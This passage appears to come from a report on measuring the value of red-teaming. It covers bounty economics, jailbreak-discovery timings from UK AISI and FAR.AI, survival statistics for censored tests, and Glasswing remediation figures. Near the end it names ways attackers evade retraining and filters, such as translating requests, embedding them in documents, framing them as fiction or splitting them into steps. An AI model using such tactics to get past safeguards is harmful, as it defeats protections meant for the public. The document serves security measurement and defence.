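| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3-high) | $123 | 5 | $3,720 | $25 |
| Claude Code | $185 | 2 | $1,350 | $93 |
| Custom agent (DeepSeek-R1) | $115 | 1 | $125 | $115 |
| Custom agent (o3-high) | $368 | 0 | $0 | undefined |

All eight agents together cost $1,175 to run and found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties. That total counts a bounty again each time another agent finds the same flaw, whereas a real programme pays only once. Counting each bounty once gives $5,825, about five times the running cost. Running the agents to patch flaws that the researchers had described cost $624, and the bounties came to $69,508, or $14,793.50 if each counts once.

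These ratios overstate the agents' cost-effectiveness. Every system was certain to contain a flaw, which a firm can't assume of its own product. The costs also leave out the researchers' labour, up to tens of hours for each system or task they added, and the time a product's owners would spend reviewing a patch.

Later agents do far better, though on different tests. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) measures how well models find and patch security bugs. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% at $5.11 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05. That is $6.56 per success for Argon and about $0.07 for Flash. A firm's cost per vulnerability may therefore depend more on its choice of model than on its red team's skill.

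The measured cost per correct patch depends on how thoroughly the patches are checked. *PatchBench* (2026) gave 11 agents 213 patching tasks for about $6,500, less than $3 per attempt. If a tester checks only that the original attack no longer works, the count of correct patches is 1.83 times the true number, largely because many patches change how the software handles harmless input. The true cost per correct patch is therefore 83% higher than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues also tested normal behaviour, but they accept that some of the patches they passed may have broken something else.

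*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI system that found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows services and drivers, which are commercial software whose source code is not public. The researchers received $203,000 in bounties, or about $5,200 per flaw.

### Paying for failed attempts

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) measured how much failed attacks on AI systems cost compared with successful ones. It gave 12 models 70 challenges, most of them ten times. In each challenge, the model had to retrieve a hidden string of text from a system whose internals it could not see. Successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, and failed runs between $0.096 and $133.35. Successful runs used 8,600 tokens on average, and failed runs used 49,200.

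A tester pays for both, so the cost of a success has to include the failures that came before it:

Cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (failures ÷ successes)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. It used an average of 15,100 tokens in a successful run and 86,800 in a failed one. Counting the failures, each success took about 113,000 tokens, 7.5 times as many as the successful run alone. The failures were long partly because the researchers did not let a model give up before it had taken 100 steps. A firm could stop its agents earlier and pay less for each failure, but it might miss flaws that take longer to find.

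The same experiment shows how average cost per vulnerability can favor the wrong tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $6.70 per run, so its 700 runs cost about $4,690 and solved 43 challenges, at $109 each. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.13 per run and solved 27, at about $3.40 each, but it missed at least 16 challenges that Claude solved. A firm that ran Gemini first and Claude second would pay at most $293 for each of those additional flaws, which is cheap if any of them could lead to a serious incident.

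### What a bounty price measures

A bounty is the price a firm pays for a report. The firm sets it with a view to attracting researchers, so it can differ greatly from the harm the flaw would do. If a red team finds 50 flaws and similar flaws earn $8,000 each, the $400,000 total estimates the price of the reports rather than the value of the work.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a bounty market in which the price paid for a flaw is separate from the damage it could cause. Researchers receive the bounty and a gain in reputation, while the vendor bears the damage from a breach. If researchers value reputation highly, a small bounty can buy a report of a very damaging flaw. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on the platform HackerOne, which found that the supply of reports depended only weakly on the size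 of the bounty.

curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless reports. The project's price for a report fell to zero, but an attacker could do as much harm with a curl flaw as before. At the other extreme, Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for previously unknown ways into an iPhone. Such a buyer pays for a reliable attack that nobody else has, and the price reflects what the buyer can do with it. A bounty also comes due whether or not the fix works, as with the $100,000 for the SharePoint break-in.

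Bounties are more useful as a market price for the testing itself. If outsiders would report the same 50 flaws for $3,000 each, and checking their reports would add $1,000 per flaw, the firm would pay $200,000 for work that costs $250,000 with its red team. The firm can make this comparison without estimating harm, but it needs evidence that outsiders would find the same kind of flaws.

### Leaky products, sound products and targets

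Suppose one red team spends $250,000 on each of two products. It finds 100 flaws in the badly built product, at $2,500 each, and two in the well-built one, at $125,000 each. The testers are the same, so the difference comes from the products. If the firm then repairs the bad product thoroughly, the team's cost per flaw will rise the following year because its earlier work helped make the product more secure.

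If the team finds nothing, the formula divides by zero, but the firm can still state a lower limit on the cost per vulnerability. If flaws turn up at random at a steady rate per dollar, a team that found one for every $83,000 on average would have only a 5% chance of finding none in $250,000 of work. The firm can therefore report, with 95% confidence, a cost of more than $83,000 per vulnerability. The firm still cannot tell whether the product is sound or the testers are weak. For example, the custom o3-high agent in BountyBench found nothing in 25 systems that all had flaws.

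Cost per vulnerability found becomes less reliable once pay or budgets depend on it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Testers can lower it by looking for easy flaws, splitting one flaw into several reports, or avoiding a well-defended component. Bounty programmes show a similar problem. The Linux news site LWN reports Stenberg's view that the hope of a reward is why "every report is labeled critical". According to Oyama and colleagues, the platform Bugcrowd announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk in the hope that a few will pay.

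Managers can also distort the figure by making reports harder to submit. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, stricter entry rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. The vendor spends less on checking reports, but attackers find more of the flaws first. If checking costs nothing, the stricter rules raise the vendor's total expected cost by 9%. If the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged, the rules benefit it only when its burden of checking is above a certain threshold. A firm that tracks only its spending per valid report could miss the extra breaches.

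### Counting an AI model's failures

Ordinary software flaws can be roughly counted by the repairs that remove them. The detection test in BountyBench, for example, identifies a flaw by the patch that stops the attack. Flaws in an AI model can seldom be counted this way, because retraining alters many behaviours at once and no single line of code corresponds to a harmful answer.

Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer questions on 20 forbidden subjects. They try 50 phrasings on each subject, and all of them work. They have found 1,000 harmful prompts at $10 each, 20 kinds of failure at $500 each, or one universal jailbreak (a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it was built to refuse) at $10,000. All three descriptions are accurate. A team that wants a low cost per vulnerability will report the prompts, although the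 developer should worry about the jailbreak.

AIRTBench contains two examples of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 challenges in 328 successful runs, which works out to $109 per challenge solved or $14 per successful run. Three models also broke into a hard target that only 6% of the people who tried it had solved, each through a different weakness. The benchmark counts this as one solved challenge, but a developer would have had three weaknesses to fix.

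Counting failures by the remedy that stops them would be closer to ordinary software practice. But the developer learns which failures a remedy stops only after trying it. A new filter might block all 1,000 prompts, or it might block only the 50 phrasings the testers used and miss other phrasings.

### Fixed severity classes and a stable scope

Defenders of the measure reply that much of this comes from careless counting. A firm can fix its severity classes in advance, test the same components each time, and report a separate cost for each class. Anthropic, for example, runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. In these internal tests, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused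 595 on the two lowest steps, a handful on the third and fourth, and ten on the fifth. A plain count would make Mythos Preview look a little more than twice as productive, and would hide the fact that only Mythos Preview took complete control of any programs.

Because the targets were the same, the difference reflects the models rather than the software. A firm can also do the reverse, using the same testers, tools and budget on two versions of its product to see which is harder to break. But if both the team and the product have changed since last year, a change in cost per vulnerability could be due to either.

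A stable scope also becomes outdated. *MobileCybench* (2026) points out that a test built on a fixed set of known flaws measures only whether an agent can rediscover them. Its design instead specifies what each mobile application must never allow and uses automatic probes to check whether an agent has made it happen, so an unexpected attack can also count. This took about 30 hours of work per application. The equivalent for an AI model is a fixed list of forbidden outcomes, such as sending a customer's data to a stranger, with a fixed budget for attempting each. The customer-service firm could then report that its testers had achieved three of 20 forbidden outcomes and failed to achieve the other 17 after spending $12,500 on each. This avoids both the division by zero and the choice between prompts and jailbreaks, but someone still has to decide which outcomes belong on the list.

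## Measuring the testing work by time to discovery

Once a firm has a fixed list of forbidden outcomes, it can record the time to discovery for each, which is the working time its testers need to produce that outcome. Testers of an AI model often look for a universal jailbreak. Timing ends at the first success, so the result does not depend on whether they count the jailbreak as one finding or count each of the thousand prompts they could write with it.

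A related measure is the price of breaking a system, or the average amount an attacker would spend before succeeding. If testers need 12 hours on average and each hour costs $150, the price is $1,800. When programs do the searching, computation is a better unit than hours. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, and one of its summary figures is the number needed to reach a 50% risk of success.

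Time to discovery is more closely related to avoided losses than cost per vulnerability is, because it is also evidence of how much work an attacker would have to do.

### Skilled testers or a weak system

Suppose the red team at the customer-service firm took ten hours on average to break last year's agent and five hours to break this year's. This could mean that the testers have improved, as the head of the red team might claim, or that the agent has become easier to break. The firm is getting more for its money if the testers are better, but should perhaps delay the release if the agent is weaker.

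As with cost per vulnerability, the firm can tell these apart only by keeping either the team or the agent fixed. If one team attacks both versions of the agent, half the testers should start with the old version and half with the new, because testers who have just broken one version know where to look in the other. To judge the testers instead, the firm can time different teams on one unchanged version.

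Targets also distort this measure, in both directions. For example, a product team that wants to report a long time to discovery can hire weaker testers or give them less access.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known timings come from UK AISI, whose staff pose as attackers to test developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert searched each model for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier model, because the expert could find and apply a publicly known flaw, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack. AISI estimates that the effort rose about 40-fold, and attributes the increase to extra layers of defence and developers' work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

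Two timings are weak evidence for a trend. If each figure is a single timing, and the expert had a constant chance of success each minute, the true ratio between the models' average times could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new attack is probably better evidence that the later model was stronger.

Some of the gap could also reflect who made the models, since AISI does not name them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team says that the latest models from some providers take the team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The time also depends on the topic, because developers have concentrated on defending against a few kinds of misuse. For other requests, the team may need only about 10 minutes. AISI found that even within a defended topic, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models whose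 weights anyone can download took very little time to break, partly because a user can switch off the monitoring around them.

Newer results suggest that strong defences now extend beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is again a single timing, on a different model.

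More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI measured success rates rather than hours to discovery, but the result still gives a firm reason not to assume that moving to a newer model will by itself make its agent safer. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into their defences.

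AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk. AISI stops timing when the model gives answers it was trained to withhold, but those answers may be wrong, or a novice may be unable to use them. Seven hours is therefore the time it takes to get an answer, and using that answer to do harm could take far longer or be impossible.

These hours also differ from what an outsider would need. OpenAI says it has given AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. This access improves the test but shortens the time to discovery.

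### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, estimates an attacker's costs in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models in July 2026. Each attack combined known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

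Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
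|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The two sets of attacks show how much the tester matters. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's success rate was therefore 12 times the random rate on one model and about 26 times on the other, although neither model had changed. But the models ranked in the same order under both sets of attacks, and both sets did best in the same domains. A ranking of systems can therefore stay the same when the tester changes, even if the hours or dollars needed to find a jailbreak do not.

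The results also differ by domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert's attacks included ten for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version, but none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains had about as many as before or more. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain. The technical report does not support this, because its attacks need to work in only one domain and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

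The dollar figures depend on what kind of attacker the calculation assumes. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the announcement gives a price of $24, which is the simple average of spending per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the price for an attacker who needs just one reliable jailbreak:

Price of breaking ≈ cost per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

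The researchers raise the estimate when many successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because an attacker who misses one will tend to miss the others. They also assume that the attacker wants statistical confidence that an attack works at least 75% of the time, which takes 103 attempts. An attacker who first screens each candidate on eight requests would pay $206, and one who gives every candidate the full test would pay $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, but a firm that wants a dollar figure for its own budget has to choose among $24, $206 and $954.

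The cost per attempt comes from the developer's price list. If a developer doubled what it charges per token, the cost of breaking its model would double even if its safeguards hadn't improved. Counting arithmetic operations, as *Risk Under Pressure* does, avoids this problem.

FAR.AI's prices also leave out labour and assume the attacker already has the toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, and it tested models in conversation rather than as agents with tools. Its automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the true counts could be higher.

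The most important limit of FAR.AI's test is that it excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so the two models that held were shown to resist only attacks fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers also search on a much larger scale. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that is about $700,000, or 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. OpenAI had probably already found and blocked most of the attacks that cost little to find, so it is not surprising that a much cheaper search found nothing afterwards.

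OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed, instead of 2.4. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can suspend their accounts, so a refusal rate is only a rough guide to how long a successful attack would take.

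### Tests that end without success

Suppose five teams each have up to ten hours to break the firm's agent. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and two stop at ten hours without breaking it. The teams worked for 36 hours in total and broke the agent three times, or once every 12 hours on average. Averaging only the three successful times gives 5.3 hours, which is misleading because it ignores the 20 hours that the other two teams spent.

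Statisticians call the two unfinished tests right-censored because their times to discovery are known only to be longer than ten hours. The figure of 12 hours assumes a constant chance of success per hour, *λ*.

1. A team that succeeds after *t* hours contributes *λe*^(−*λt*) to the likelihood of the results.
2. A team that stops at ten hours without success contributes *e*^(−10*λ*).
3. Multiplying all five terms gives *λ*³*e*^(−36*λ*).
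4. This is largest when *λ* = 3/36, an average of 12 hours per break.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only three successes, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 58 hours. A firm that timed its agent at 12 hours last year and 20 hours this year, with five teams each time, would have little reason to think anything had improved.

The rate may not be constant. Testers usually try their best ideas first, so a team that has failed for ten hours may have a lower chance of success in the eleventh hour than it had in the first. In that case, the true average is longer than 12 hours. Two other summaries don't assume a constant rate. Three of the five teams had succeeded by the ninth hour, so the median is nine hours. The average time spent under the ten-hour limit, counting each unfinished test as ten hours, is 7.2 hours.

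The reason for stopping a test also matters. *NeuralSurv* (2025) reviews the standard method, which assumes that the stopping time is independent of the time to the event, given the known characteristics of each case. A ten-hour limit set in advance meets this condition. If a manager instead stops the teams that seem to be making no progress, the abandoned tests are the ones that would have taken longest, and the estimated time to discovery is too low.

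In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to AI agents. Their automated attacker tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, and they record which plan, if any, succeeds first. They score each agent by adding up the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after one plan, after two plans, and so on up to ten. Suppose the attacker succeeds on half the tasks against each of two agents, always with the first plan against one agent and always with the tenth against the other. The first agent would score 5 and the second 0.5, although the plain success rate would be 50% for both.

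When no test succeeds, the firm can only set a lower limit on the average time to discovery, as it does for cost per vulnerability. If five teams each fail for ten hours, the firm can be 95% confident that the average is above 16.7 hours, assuming a constant rate of discovery. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a limit of this kind. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show which is stronger. The limit applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,000, someone who spent $1,000 would still have about a 7% chance of success.

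All these calculations need an accurate count of hours, which is hard to get when testers work from home on their own schedules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a defence that Anthropic uses, estimates the hours from logs. The researchers divided time into blocks, counted the blocks in which a tester was active, and chose the block length whose totals best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. They caution that testers may have overstated their hours. If the teams in the example overstated theirs by a quarter, the true average would be 9.6 hours, not 12.

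### From hours to money

A longer time to discovery is worth money only if it stops an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer needs to know to convert hours into expected harm. Like FAIR, its model multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage per success. Testing measures only one input to that chance, the time that safeguards add to an attempt. The developer also needs to know how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed in a given time without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would estimate these from expert surveys and tests of the AI model's capabilities. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but think it is more helpful than no model.

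Suppose 40 people a year try to jailbreak the customer-service agent, each working alone and as skilled as the firm's testers. Repairs raise the average time to discovery from 12 hours to 120. The number of successful attackers then depends heavily on their patience:

| Hours before each attacker gives up | Successes a year at 12 hours | Successes a year at 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
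| 10 | 23 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 40 | 23 |

If each successful attack costs the firm $10,000 on average, the same test result corresponds to annual savings from the repairs of about $29,000 against attackers who give up after an hour, $194,000 against those who persist for ten hours, and $174,000 against those who persist for 100. The saving is lower at 100 hours than at ten because more than half of the attackers who persist that long still get in.

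The estimate depends on attackers' skill as much as on their patience. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert's seven hours. If the firm's attackers took ten times as long as its testers, the figures in the 120-hour column would apply to the system before the repairs. But there may be many more attackers than testers. If 100 people with the testers' skill worked separately on a system that takes 12 hours to break, the first would succeed after about seven minutes on average.

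Once someone publishes a working method, other attackers no longer face the delay. Nearly all 40 attackers in the table would then succeed, even those who give up after an hour. AISI's 10-minute result came from a flaw that was already public, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching. An automated method has a similar effect because it replaces hours of expert work with computing that anyone with the program can buy. An attacker may also avoid the delay by choosing another model, so seven hours of protection on one model is worth little if a comparable one takes 10 minutes to break.

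The damage per success is no easier to estimate. A jailbreak found in 10 minutes may expose customers' data and so do more damage than one that took seven hours to find but reveals little of use. Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly makes a model's safeguards useless. In their scenario, harm rises only after a delay, because an attempt to cause it takes weeks or months even with the model's full help. With their example figures, the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below the limit. They assume the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, and acknowledge the argument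 is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

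## Measuring the testing work by how fast flaws are fixed

A finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. Remediation velocity measures how quickly and completely that happens.

Slow repairs can eliminate the return on red-teaming. Suppose the customer-service firm spends $250,000 on testing, the red team finds all its flaws at the start of the year, and the $320,000 benefit assumes that engineers fix them at once. If the benefit builds up evenly over the year, repairs that take 14 days reduce it to about $308,000, a return of 23%. Repairs that take 90 days reduce it to about $241,000, which is less than the testing cost, even though the red team did the same work.

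### Three measures of speed

A firm can calculate remediation velocity in several ways:

- Mean time to fix is the average number of days from report to repair.
- The share fixed by a deadline is the proportion of findings that engineers repair within a set period, such as 90 days.
- The share that returns on retest is the proportion of repaired findings that testers can reproduce when they try again.

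The first two depend on which dates the firm uses. It can count from the day a tester reports a flaw or the day an engineer confirms it, and stop when an engineer writes a patch, when the firm releases the patch, or when users install it. According to Stenberg's weekly newsletter of 14 November 2026, curl had 18 vulnerability advisories pending for its next release. Even where the developers had written the patch, users would remain exposed until they installed that release.

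Many firms can base the deadline on the software industry's disclosure convention. Researchers usually publish a vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

### How 14 days can mean more than 90

Suppose a red team reports 100 flaws on the same day. Ninety days later, engineers have fixed 20 of them, taking 14 days on average, and 80 are still open. The firm can truthfully report a mean time to fix of 14 days. But the median for all 100 flaws is more than 90 days, because more than half are still open.

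The open flaws are right-censored, like the red-team exercises that ended without a jailbreak, so the same method applies. The 20 fixed flaws were open for a total of 280 days and the other 80 for 7,200 days, so engineers fixed one flaw per 374 days of open time. If the repair rate is constant, the average time to fix is 374 days. If engineers did the easy repairs first, the true average is probably longer.

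The mean time to fix is also misleading because it gets worse when the firm fixes old flaws. If engineers fix 40 of the old flaws on day 91, the mean jumps from 14 days to 65. A manager whose bonus depended on the mean would therefore have a reason to leave those flaws unfixed.

The share of findings fixed by the 90-day deadline avoids this problem. It is 20%, and later repairs cannot lower it. But the firm must leave out findings less than 90 days old. If it includes another 100 that arrive in the final week, the share drops to 10% even though repairs have not slowed.

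### Project Glasswing from candidate to patch

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, has produced an unusually detailed public record of what happens to a large number of findings. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 it had 23,019 candidate flaws, and the model had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. Of those checked, they judged 90.6% valid and 62.4% high or critical in severity.

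Anthropic estimates that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Only the model had rated 175 of the 530, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check.

In the same update, Anthropic says high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the 75 patched flaws, it leaves out the 455 still open, and the true average could be far longer.

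Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later figures make it possible to check how much the 90-day window explains. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

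| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates or not real flaws, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches, so the true share could be higher. Still, the shortage of people to check and repair the flaws seems to explain more of the shortfall in May than the 90-day window does.

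### Two counts of the same repairs

The most persistent critic of these results is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. In September, he counted 202 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 245 marked as withdrawn (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, the number fixed had risen by only 15, to 217, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that the project is "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings." Anthropic had not responded to the magazine before publication.

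KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) finds that Garrity and Anthropic counted fixes differently. Garrity counted the flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which it knows the maintainers have released a fix. By Anthropic's count, patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 between Garrity's two articles, an increase of 208, compared with 15 by Garrity's count.

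The choice of denominator matters just as much. Garrity's 217 repairs are 0.6% of all candidates, while Anthropic's 629 are 12% of the flaws it reported. The second percentage is a fairer measure of maintainers, who cannot fix flaws nobody has told them about. But a firm that paid for the search would also want to know how many candidates never reached an engineer. As of 2 November, Anthropic had yet to send nearly 33,000 of its 37,966 candidates to maintainers, and measuring repair time from the date of the report leaves out that wait.

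The withdrawals are weaker evidence against the project than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn entry may be a retracted finding, a flaw that was already known, or an entry that Anthropic edited and listed again. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also cites a jump in duplicates from two to 1,670 as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice.

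Garrity has better evidence that delay wastes findings. He identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security firm AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases show part of what would have happened without Anthropic's reports, because the maintainers fixed the flaws anyway. Anthropic's count of 629 patches excludes them, since it includes only patches that came after a report. Even so, some of the 629 may have been responses to someone else's report of the same flaw.

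In June, Schneier (2026) made the more basic complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check. The ledger partly answers this complaint. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so once the details are public, anyone can confirm that they match the original record. Until then, outsiders can see little more than a finding's status and severity ratings.

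### Real bugs, but fewer vulnerabilities

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed are valid. These are about 17% of all findings, and the valid ones include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubts the percentage, given the number of duplicates and withdrawals.

curl's experience suggests how both sides can have a point. Of Anthropic's 45 unreviewed reports to the project, 41 (91%) described real problems, close to the company's overall figure, but only five described vulnerabilities. A firm that pays for 45 vulnerabilities and gets five has reason to be disappointed, even if nearly all of the other reports help it improve its software.

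The model's severity ratings also differ from the maintainers'. Among flaws rated by both, Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In their May checks, the outside firms also lowered many of the model's ratings. Maintainers know which parts of their software an attacker can reach, so their ratings are usually the better guide, though they have a reason to play down flaws in their own work.

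Firms often set shorter deadlines for more serious flaws, so severity ratings affect how speed is measured. If a model overrates the severity of half the flaws it finds, engineers will either miss many of the short deadlines or meet them by neglecting more dangerous flaws. The firm should settle severity ratings before it judges anyone's speed, and should record any later changes.

### Firms that repair their own code

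Companies that search their own products for flaws have fewer people to persuade to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, using a less capable model. It attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

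The comparison is plausible, but neither number is a rate. To calculate one, a reader would need to know how many flaws Mozilla and the other companies had found and how long each stayed open. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) also reports a count, not a rate. A count of repairs is more informative than a count of findings because it includes only flaws that someone acted on, but 400 repairs could be any share of the flaws a company knows about.

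The public record also understates what Glasswing has achieved. KIberblick points out that Anthropic's open-source totals leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The 217 and the 629 cover only open-source software, the part of the project where repair is hardest.

### When engineers cannot keep up

Extra testing is worth much less once engineers can't fix flaws as fast as the red team finds them. Suppose a firm's red team finds four flaws a month and its engineers can fix five. The firm then doubles its spending on testing, and the team finds eight a month. The backlog grows by three a month and reaches 36 after a year. If engineers fix flaws in the order they were found, a new finding will wait about seven months.

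The firm has doubled the number of findings from 48 to 96 a year, but repairs have risen only from 48 to 60. Unless the longer list helps the engineers choose more dangerous flaws to fix, the firm has spent most of the second $250,000 on findings that nobody fixes. It would probably have reduced its risk more by hiring another engineer.

Anthropic has met this limit too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidates by October but had been able to review only about 6,000. Its new service therefore sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, without human review. This avoids Anthropic's review backlog but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

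A slower search can sometimes result in a larger share of findings being fixed. KIberblick's own scanning project checks each finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. This figure is only suggestive, because the scanning project is small and KIberblick has an interest in presenting its method well. KIberblick may also have chosen projects with unusually responsive maintainers.

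### What counts as a fix for an AI model

The firm has to choose among remedies less exact than a code patch, because no single line of code makes the customer-service agent's underlying model write phishing emails.

A developer can fix a flaw by retraining the model on examples of the attack paired with the responses it wants. It can also add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks harmful, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. A third option is to narrow the agent's access by taking away a tool, limiting the data it can read or restricting who can use it. Meta did this when it disabled its Instagram support tool.

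Retraining and filters can both fail when an attacker rewords the request. In retraining, developers can show the model only some of the ways to ask for a phishing email, and they rely on it to treat the rest similarly. It may instead learn to refuse only requests that resemble the examples in wording or format. An attacker can then translate the request, hide it in a longer document, present it as fiction or split it into steps that each look harmless. A filter has the same difficulty recognising harmful requests it has never seen.

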